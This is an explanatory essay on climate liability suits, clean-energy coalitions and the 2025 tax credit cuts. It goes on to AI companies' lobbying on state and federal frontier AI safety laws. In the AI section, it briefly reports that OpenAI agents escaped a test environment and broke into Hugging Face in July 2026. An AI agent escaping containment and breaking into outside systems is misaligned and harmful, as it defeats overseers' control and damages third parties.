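The lawsuits that the 2017 plan would have ended were moving slowly through the courts. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. The local governments claim that the companies misled the public about climate change, and that this increased fuel sales and made the damage worse. They want money to help cover the costs of floods, wildfires and other harm.

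Exxon and Suncor spent years trying to move Boulder's climate lawsuit to federal court, but the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023, according to CPR News' *Colorado Supreme Court considers whether Boulder’s climate lawsuit against Exxon and Suncor* (2025). In May 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the lawsuit could proceed under state law. The companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026.

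The companies argue that Boulder is using Colorado law to regulate worldwide emissions, and that only the federal government can do this. Earlier Supreme Court decisions limit a state's power to apply its own law to pollution from another state, as The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) explains. The Trump administration supports the companies, although it has been giving up federal authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

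Boulder replies that it is seeking compensation for deception, not limits on emissions. *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to states' lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s and opioid manufacturers in the 2010s, and asked why federal law should block this one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw little difference between making oil companies pay for climate damage and regulating emissions worldwide. He also warned that the damages could "bankrupt" some companies, according to *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (Grist, 2026).

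The disagreement over the lawsuit's purpose also affects whether a carbon tax could replace it. A national tax could reasonably replace the lawsuit if the suit is really a charge on emissions, but it is a poor replacement if the suit is compensation for deception, because honest companies would pay the tax too.

The Court may avoid the question, because several justices doubted that they could review the case before a trial had produced a final judgment. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so the others could also split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. In either case Boulder's lawsuit would continue. A broad ruling for the companies could end many similar cases. There are more than 30 by Woodruff's count and nearly 60 according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026). The Court will probably not decide before spring 2027, according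 to Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026).

### Superfund laws

In 2024, Vermont and New York tried another way to make oil companies pay, passing climate superfund laws named after the federal law on hazardous waste sites. These laws charge large fossil fuel companies for climate damage according to their past emissions, so the state does not have to prove that a company deceived anyone. New York set out to collect $75 billion over 25 years.

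Unlike a carbon tax, a superfund charge is based on fuel the company has already sold, so selling less oil next year would not reduce it. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) notes that a broad ruling against state climate claims in the Boulder case would also make superfund laws harder to defend.

### Seeking the waiver without the tax

If Exxon and Suncor win a broad ruling, oil companies will get much of the protection that the 2017 plan offered them, without a carbon tax. Politicians have also proposed protecting them through legislation. According to Drilled News, which investigates the fossil fuel industry, an early draft of a 2020 pandemic relief bill would have given energy companies and other businesses legal immunity for some of their work during the emergency. This provision was much narrower than the council's waiver because it covered only the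 pandemic, and Congress removed it before passing the bill.

In June 2025, sixteen Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to consider a broader liability shield for energy companies, modeled on a 2005 law that protects gun manufacturers from many lawsuits. Republican legislators in Congress and several states have since worked on bills to block climate claims.

None of this proves that the companies' support for a carbon tax was a pretense. Any defendant would like to end a lawsuit, and a company that would accept a tax in exchange for a waiver would prefer the waiver without the tax. In the example, the complete plan is worth 4 to the producer and the waiver alone is worth 8. Its preference for the waiver alone shows only that it was willing to accept the tax to get the waiver and did not want the tax for its own sake.

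However, the company would have less reason to support a carbon tax if it got the waiver separately. The EPA has already begun to repeal its greenhouse gas standards. A producer that no longer faced regulations or lawsuits would gain nothing from the 2017 bargain, and the tax would only add to its costs 10.

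## Whether clean-energy industries can outweigh fossil fuel lobbies

Oil companies could endorse a carbon tax at little risk because Congress was nowhere near passing one. Some political scientists think governments can change this by first building up companies that would profit from limits on carbon. These companies would form a countervailing lobby against those that would lose from the limits. The United States tried this with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but in July 2025 Congress repealed much of its support for clean energy.

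### Subsidies first, carbon pricing later

In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues proposed starting with green industrial policy, meaning government support for industries that help to cut emissions. Many economists would start with a carbon price instead. According to *How to beat the climate crisis* (2015), a summary from their university, Meckling and colleagues favored measures such as feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable electricity, and mandates that make utilities buy a share of it. These measures benefit a small number of well-organized companies, which by Olson's argument are the most likely to lobby.

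A subsidy or mandate gives companies a reason to build wind farms or battery factories. These companies, and the suppliers, workers and landowners they pay, earn money because of the policy and defend it when opponents attack it. As the industry grows, it gains political influence and can eventually help pass a carbon price, which makes fossil fuels more expensive.

Clean-energy subsidies can fail to create an industry that outweighs fossil fuel lobbies. Companies may claim the subsidy for projects they had already planned, so no new industry appears. They may lobby only for their own subsidy, or lobby for climate policy as a whole and lose. Even a successful industry may not want a carbon price. For example, a wind farm with a guaranteed price of $80 per megawatt-hour earns $80 whether or not a carbon price raises what other power stations charge.

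Timing also matters, because opponents of a law may win an election before the industry is strong enough to defend it. Suppose the industry needs assets worth 100 to defend the law, starts with 20 and adds 20 a year. It will reach 100 after four years, but will have only 60 if opponents win after two.

### Germany, Ohio and Kansas

Germany came close to following this sequence. From 1991 its utilities had to buy renewable electricity at rates set by law. When the government proposed lower rates in 1997, wind companies, farmers, the metalworkers' union and the machinery makers' association protested, and parliament kept the existing rates. A new law in 2000 guaranteed rates for 20 years. Renewable sources supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2000 and more than half in 2023.

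In 2012 the German government sharply cut payments for new solar installations, and several leading German panel makers went bankrupt as cheaper Chinese panels took over the market. The coalition survived the loss of these members because wind companies, installers and farmers remained in it.

Organized groups seem to have mattered more than any change in households' opinions. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and Britain for several years and found that living with solar panels did not change people's party loyalties or their interest in politics.

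It is less clear that the renewable industry made carbon pricing possible. When the European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005, renewables supplied only about a tenth of German electricity. Germany's own carbon price on heating and motor fuels, which began in 2021, fits the theory better.

*Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), by the political scientist Leah Stokes, examines American states where the sequence broke down. Stokes argues that neither legislators nor companies can foresee all the effects of a complicated energy law when it passes. Once utilities and fossil fuel companies learn what the law will cost them, they try to weaken it through legislatures, regulators and the courts, often before the new industry can stop them.

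In 2008 Ohio's legislature voted almost unanimously to require that 12.5% of electricity come from renewable sources by 2025. It froze the requirement in 2014, then in 2019 cut it to 8.5% and scheduled it to end after 2026. The 2019 law also subsidized coal plants, as well as two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy later admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023.

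Kansas made its renewable requirement voluntary in 2015. Wind companies accepted this in a deal that also stopped a proposed tax on wind power. Wind generation in the state kept growing, because wind power was by then cheap enough to grow without the requirement.

### Investment in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and the factories that supply them. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of American climate policymakers, describes the act as a compromise that encouraged clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests, but no Republican in Congress voted for it.

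Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that investment in Republican areas would protect the law. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) reports that companies had announced $327 billion of clean-energy investment in Republican-held House districts by September 2024, and $95 billion in Democratic ones. Republican districts therefore had 78% of the total. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* puts their share at 85% of the expected investment and 68% of the jobs.

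In January 2025, when Republicans had a House majority of three seats or fewer, Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. In August 2024, fourteen of them had signed a letter defending the credits. Twenty-one Republicans signed another letter in early 2025, E&E News reported in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*.

But investment in a district did not reliably predict what its representative would do. The 25 Republican districts with the most investment had $177 billion in total, yet only two of their representatives had signed the August letter. On May 1, 2025, 38 House Republicans (2025) wrote to the chairman of the tax committee to demand full repeal. Four of the signers represented those districts, and another three were on Mihan and Fankhauser's list of likely opponents of repeal.

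Republicans who defended the credits never publicly threatened to defeat the budget bill that contained the cuts, according to Brugger and Picon (2025), in *Moderates promised to protect green credits. They folded*. The House passed the final version by 218 to 214, so two more Republican defections would have stopped it. Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick were the only Republicans who voted against it. Massie had signed the letter demanding full repeal, and Fitzpatrick's district had none of the investment that Mihan and Fankhauser counted.

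### Which credits survived

The table uses official estimates from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The estimates run to 2033 for some credits and 2034 for others, so the amounts are only roughly comparable.

| Credit | Change in July 2025 | Effect on federal cost | Main business supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clean power plants | Wind and solar must start construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027; other types have until the end of 2032 to start construction | −$152 billion | Wind and solar developers; nuclear and geothermal companies |
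| Electric vehicles | Ended after September 2025 | −$190 billion | Carmakers, battery companies |
| Home solar and similar equipment | Ended after 2025 | −$77 billion | Installers |
| Clean-energy manufacturing | Ends sooner for wind parts and critical minerals | −$49 billion | Solar, battery and wind factories |
| Hydrogen | Plants must start construction before 2028 instead of 2033 | −$6 billion | Oil and industrial gas companies |
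| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign ties | None | Electricity companies |
| Carbon capture | Raised by about 40% for carbon dioxide that companies reuse | +$11 billion | Oil companies, industrial plants |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 | +$26 billion | Biofuel producers, farm groups |

Established companies backed most of the tax credits that did best. Brugger and Picon note that Republicans had long supported nuclear power and biofuels. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied on the carbon capture, hydrogen and clean fuel credits, according to Axios (2025).

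The carbon capture credit used to pay companies more for storing carbon dioxide permanently than for using it to force more oil out of old fields. A new law ended that difference, which Cavanaugh writes in *Carbon Capture and Sequestration* could increase oil production. The law also added a credit for producers of metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel.

The wind and solar lobby lost despite outspending other lobbies. The American Clean Power Association spent $3.8 million on lobbying between April and June 2025, compared with $2.1 million for the American Petroleum Institute and $320,000 for the Nuclear Energy Institute. Outspending other lobbies was not enough with the 2009 climate bill either. An industry in danger has more reason to spend, so the 2025 figures do not show that lobbying was useless.

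The wind and solar lobby won some concessions. Cama and Brugger (2025) report in *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few* that developers got a year to start construction and that the Senate dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects that used too much Chinese equipment. A lobbyist for solar manufacturers told them that manufacturers had done better than developers.

Much of the visible pressure to end the credits early came from activists, not large oil companies. Inside Climate News' *On Senate Floor, Tillis Offered Inside Look Into the Lobbying* describes the role of Alex Epstein, an author who has worked for fossil fuel clients. Epstein argued that unless the wind and solar credits ended during President Trump's term, a later government would extend them again. The head of the American Energy Alliance, a group that opposes the credits, told Cama and Brugger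 much the same. Both men seem to have thought that the clean-energy industry's position would strengthen over time, as Meckling and colleagues had predicted.

### What voters noticed

Local investment could also have protected the credits by changing how people voted. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) used a 2024 survey of 5,026 adults to compare people living at different distances from new projects in the same state. Those in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to have noticed a project, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The study could rule out an effect of more than about 7 points on whether people credited the administration, but not a smaller one.

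Voters had little help in connecting the new factories to Biden. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 clean-energy factories and found that Republican governors had commented on 59% of the projects in their states without crediting Biden. Companies also credited governors and local officials more often than the president. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that 49% of people surveyed held their governor at least partly responsible for the investments, while 41% held Biden responsible.

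The 2024 election results suggest that clean-energy investment had little effect on voting, on average. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint, compared changes in voting in counties that received investment with changes in similar counties that did not, and found no consistent reward or punishment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported Biden's policies, found a gain for Democrats of about 0.11 points in a county with a typical number of projects, but that estimate also covers projects under two other laws.

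Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no average effect, but did find a shift of 2 to 3 points towards Democrats in counties where imports and the move away from fossil fuels both threatened jobs. A result limited to some counties warrants caution, but Pike found a similar pattern in a survey that followed individual voters.

Opinions about renewable energy changed more than votes did. The 2022 law gave extra credits to areas that depended on fossil fuel jobs or revenue and had unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared them with similar areas where unemployment was too low to qualify. The qualifying areas gained 33% more renewable capacity, or 11% after Balkir accounted for projects companies had already planned. Support for state renewable mandates rose 5 points more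 than in the other areas, and 10.5 points more among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party.

Balkir contrasts this result with Stokes's claim that interest groups can prevent a policy from building its own support. But Stokes focused mainly on organized interests that weaken laws even when the public likes them. People in these areas could favor renewable mandates and still elect representatives who voted to end the credits.

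### When local industry changes a vote in Congress

Local industry sometimes influences legislators directly. In 2023 the House voted 221 to 201 to overturn Biden's pause on new solar tariffs. CSIS found that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for the tariffs, and that this helped explain why twelve Democrats opposed Biden. The number of companies developing solar projects in a district had no significant effect.

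That vote concerned a single issue, while the 2025 credits were part of a bill that contained most of Trump's program. Suppose a Republican values the credits at 10, and the rest of the bill and the party's goodwill together at 50. Voting against the bill to save the credits would leave that member 40 worse off, so a threat to do so would not be believable. Senator Thom Tillis, whose state of North Carolina had received $21 billion of investment, opposed the bill after announcing that he would not seek reelection. He also objected to its cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50.

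### Why the industry could not save its credits

Party loyalty probably explains most of the vote, but not which credits survived. The 2022 law had also supported nuclear power and carbon capture. Republicans could defend these without seeming to defend Biden, while Trump was openly hostile to wind power and electric vehicles.

Cost also mattered, because Republicans wanted savings to help pay for tax cuts, and the credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles were among the most expensive. But cost was not the only factor. Congress ended the credit for home energy improvements, which saved $21.2 billion according to the Congressional Research Service, and kept the credit for existing nuclear plants, although an earlier estimate found that ending it would save $24.9 billion.

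The industry's youth is a weaker explanation for wind and solar, because solar had received federal credits since 1978 and wind since 1992. But their main lobby group, the American Clean Power Association, dates only from 2021, and many of the battery factories were new or unfinished.

A better explanation is that the cuts fell mainly on future projects, because wind and solar projects that began construction before 2025 kept their existing credits. The future projects had investors and developers, but they did not yet employ many workers or generate much local tax revenue. The owner of a finished wind farm might even gain if fewer competitors were built.

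Some companies also had fossil fuel assets that reduced their losses. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) uses a model of the American energy system to compare the current rules with the 2022 law and Biden's power plant regulations. In the model, coal generation from 2025 to 2035 averages 91% higher under the current rules, and gas generation 10% higher. Suppose a utility loses $10 million because it builds fewer solar farms but earns $6 million more by running its gas plants harder. Its net loss is $4 million, so it has less reason to lobby than a company that builds only solar farms and loses the full $10 million. Carmakers were in a similar position because they lost the electric vehicle credits but could expect looser emission standards for their gasoline cars.

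In Bermel's model, 74% of the clean capacity expected under the earlier policies is still built, and 67% of the expected emission cuts still occur. This is weak evidence that the clean-energy lobby succeeded, because the surviving credits hardly affect how much capacity is built in the model. Most of that capacity results from falling costs and state policies. The model also leaves out the Trump administration's permit freezes and stop-work orders, which Bermel expects to slow construction further.

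Germany's support for renewables was harder to cut than the American credits, which were part of the federal budget and had become closely associated with one president. German electricity customers paid for the support through their bills until 2022, so reducing it would not have freed federal money for tax cuts. More than one major party also backed it. The Christian Democrats led the government that passed the first feed-in law, and they kept the 2000 law when they returned to power in 2005.

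### Why CFCs needed no new industry

CFC producers expected to make many of the substitutes themselves, so their existing lobby began to support ozone controls when their interests changed. Governments therefore did not have to create a new industry to oppose them.

The closest equivalents in energy are the credits that established companies can use, such as those for nuclear plants, biofuels and carbon capture. Most of these survived in 2025. DuPont's substitutes gave it a reason to support limits on CFCs, but an oil company that receives a credit for using carbon dioxide to produce more oil has no such reason to support limits on oil.

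## How frontier AI companies lobby, and what the two industries suggest

AI companies, their executives and their investors paid for campaigns on both sides of AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wanted a light national rule in place of differing state laws. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give the money to candidates.) Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, backed candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave half of the $80 million that the network's Public First Action committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

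### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, compared with Meta's $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

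Adding the first-half figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) brings federal lobbying spending over nine months to $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Anthropic also donated about $40 million to Public First Action, about seven times what it spent on lobbying.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost it in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First $15 million supporting him.

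In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is weak evidence of either group's influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The candidates Leading the Future supported also did not always agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules.

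Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he would not give again. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

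### The state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

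Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI lobbied against it. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Bores had written.

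Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass.

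In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during development. On September 9 its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature.

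Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 sets up a process for approving organizations that can assess AI risks, but does not require developers to hire one (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.

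### Attempts to override the states

Most of the industry wanted Congress to preempt these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that the administration considered too burdensome (Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)).

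xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general signed a statement against broad preemption, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026).

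Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. It would also preempt new state obligations on those subjects. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a California congressman who thought both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and audits.

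Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the change. As of December 1, 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House on September 29. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

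### Endorsement and conduct

The table lists some of the companies' endorsements next to what they did. It includes a dispute over liability in Illinois, which Munis (2026) describes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, and the super PACs Meta set up, which Transformer mentions in *A deal not worth making*.

| Company | Endorsed | Other conduct | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
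| OpenAI | SB 53 after it became law; RAISE Act; SB 315; SB 813; AB 1405; national rules; White House accord | Opposed SB 1047; lobbied against SB 53; backed a liability shield; its president funded Leading the Future | Lehane; Quiroz-Gutierrez; Munis; Scripps News |
| Anthropic | SB 53; SB 315; White House accord | Funded Public First Action; opposed the liability shield | Scripps News; Munis |
| Google | White House accord | Opposed SB 1047 | Infobae |
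| Meta | White House accord | Opposed SB 1047; set up its own super PACs | Infobae; Transformer |
| xAI | White House accord | Sued over Colorado's AI law | Infobae; Broadband Breakfast |
| Nvidia | White House accord | Lobbied to sell advanced chips to China | Infobae; Lau and colleagues |

OpenAI's record is the least consistent. In September it listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported, without mentioning its lobbying before the law passed. It risked little by supporting SB 813 and AB 1405, because the legislature had already approved both. It endorsed the RAISE Act, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against the law's author. However, Brockman gave his own money, and objections from OpenAI employees suggest that he did not speak for the whole company.

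### Audits and limits on training

What a developer could lose depends on the rule. Illinois's law caps the fine for a repeated violation at $3 million. Transformer reported that Anthropic was projecting annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $3 million in less than an hour and a half. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). A year of the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 2% of $20 billion.

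Reporting and audits also let a company keep training and selling what it likes, as long as it follows its own plan. Limiting how powerful a model it may train would threaten the products investors expect it to sell next.

A developer could recover part of that loss by switching chips from training to serving customers, since many chips can do both. Suppose a data center is worth 100 if it trains new models and 70 if it only serves customers. A limit on training would cost its owner 30. But if every developer switched, the price of serving customers would fall, and the data center might be worth only 40. Switching therefore recovers less of the loss when the whole industry does it than when a single company does.

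The effect on finished models is the opposite. A model that earns 10 a month and becomes obsolete after a year earns 120 in total. If nobody were allowed to train a better one for another year, the model could earn up to 240. The company with the best existing model might therefore gain from a limit that bound all its rivals, as the holders of free quotas gained in the earlier example. A company that was behind would lose its chance to catch up.

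OpenAI has moved closer to accepting limits. In June 2026 it wanted mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release them (CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026)). In September it said governments should agree on when development "should slow or stop". It named no threshold, so it committed to much less than if it had supported a particular limit.

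The June proposal had a similar weakness. Its main requirements depend on prerequisites it does not state, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company can safely endorse duties that nobody can yet enforce, much as oil companies could endorse a carbon tax that Congress was not going to pass.

### Selling a safer model

DuPont could plan to sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI developers have no such substitute to sell. A safer model is mostly the same product with extra testing and monitoring, which OpenAI says "require meaningful compute" and have delayed its research.

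Regulation could still help a developer sell safety. Suppose customers would pay 110 for a model they knew to be safe and 100 for any other, and the safeguards cost 5. If customers cannot tell the difference, a developer that adds the safeguards loses 5. With a trustworthy audit, it would gain 5 instead. Lehane makes the related argument that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust. But audits that only check whether a company followed its own plan would be of limited help to customers, and companies whose customers do not care about safety would gain nothing.

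Auditors have a clearer interest in regulation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market of licensed verifiers. These firms could form a small lobby to keep the law, as wind companies did to defend Germany's renewable energy payments.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Critics close to the White House accuse the large developers of seeking rules that would protect their dominance, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made the same point to Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state requirements, warning that young firms often could not absorb compliance costs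 that large ones could.

How much regulation protects large AI companies from competitors depends on whom the rules cover. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of size, it takes 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.05% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. The relative burden is therefore heavy for a company just above the revenue threshold in SB 53 and SB 315, while a start-up below it pays nothing. OpenAI has asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers too, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden them. But the exemption might not last, and a company that expected to cross the threshold soon would have to prepare to comply.

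A duty to monitor use could favor closed models like OpenAI's, because a developer can monitor its own servers but not every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Trade groups criticized SB 315 partly for its possible effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Lehane said national rules should not become a way to restrict open models. He also said most of them do not compete at the frontier, so OpenAI may give up little by taking this position.

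OpenAI has another competitive reason to want mandatory rules. It tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, at what it called "great cost", and a law would make Anthropic, Google and other large rivals bear similar costs. DuPont likewise wanted limits that bound its European competitors.

### A floor or a ceiling

Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). A carmaker facing different rules in 40% of its market could build two versions of a car, but an AI developer has less reason to train a second model for three states, and a safety plan for its existing model covers users everywhere. State safety laws therefore tend to set a national standard, and a developer's extra costs come mainly from repeated audits and reports.

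OpenAI at first wanted Congress, rather than the states, to set the rules. It now encourages states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt. Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Similar laws remove most of the cost of complying with different rules in each state, so a developer that still wants a limit on how strict state laws can be is probably more worried about stricter laws in future.

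The super PAC Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends mostly on lighter regulation speeding up adoption, rather than on reducing duplicated paperwork.

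Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. The companies' reactions to it would show what they mean by a national standard. A company that supported the July version but opposes hers mainly wanted protection from stricter state laws.

### Liability

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most directly over SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill. It would have protected developers from liability if a model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The protection applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would make developers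 liable for certain harms to children.

SB 3444 resembled the bargain that the Climate Leadership Council offered oil companies in 2017, but its terms were better for the AI industry. Oil companies would have paid a carbon tax in return for protection from liability, while AI developers would have had to write a safety plan, and California already required a similar one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that it will have to pay $20 billion after a disaster. Its expected cost is $20 million a year, so if the safety plan costs $2 million, the protection is worth ten times as much as the plan costs.

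Legal experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass. OpenAI's support for it still suggests that the company wanted more than to prevent catastrophes, since that goal alone wouldn't require limiting what it might owe victims. OpenAI could want both safer AI and less legal risk. Anthropic would also have qualified for the liability shield, so it gave up a possible benefit by opposing the bill, although opposing an unpopular bill also suited its reputation.

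### Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Nvidia has little to fear from audits of AI models because it mainly sells chips. Export controls matter more to it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Congress has since considered a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic has publicly supported strict export controls, which would hold back its Chinese rivals at Nvidia's expense.

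Cloud providers rent computing power to many developers. A limit on training would reduce their sales, but an audit of one developer's safety plan hardly affects them. They have a larger stake in a bill that would charge data center developers for electricity costs that households now pay. Anthropic also lobbied on that bill, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so it has the interests of both.

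Investors who back many young companies have reason to fear rules that extend beyond the largest developers, which may explain why Andreessen and Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future. AI regulation was probably only one of their concerns, since they gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

The lobby for regulation is also mixed. Labor unions, consumer groups and state attorneys general have fought preemption, usually for reasons broader than catastrophic risk. Public First has more money for elections, but much of it comes from Anthropic, which the rules would cover. If Anthropic's interests changed, supporters of regulation could lose their largest known corporate donor.

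Opponents of regulation also benefit from the Senate's 60-vote rule, as opponents of the 2009 climate bill did. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the election. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so a bill would need the support of at least four Republicans.

### Concern about risk, or protection from competitors

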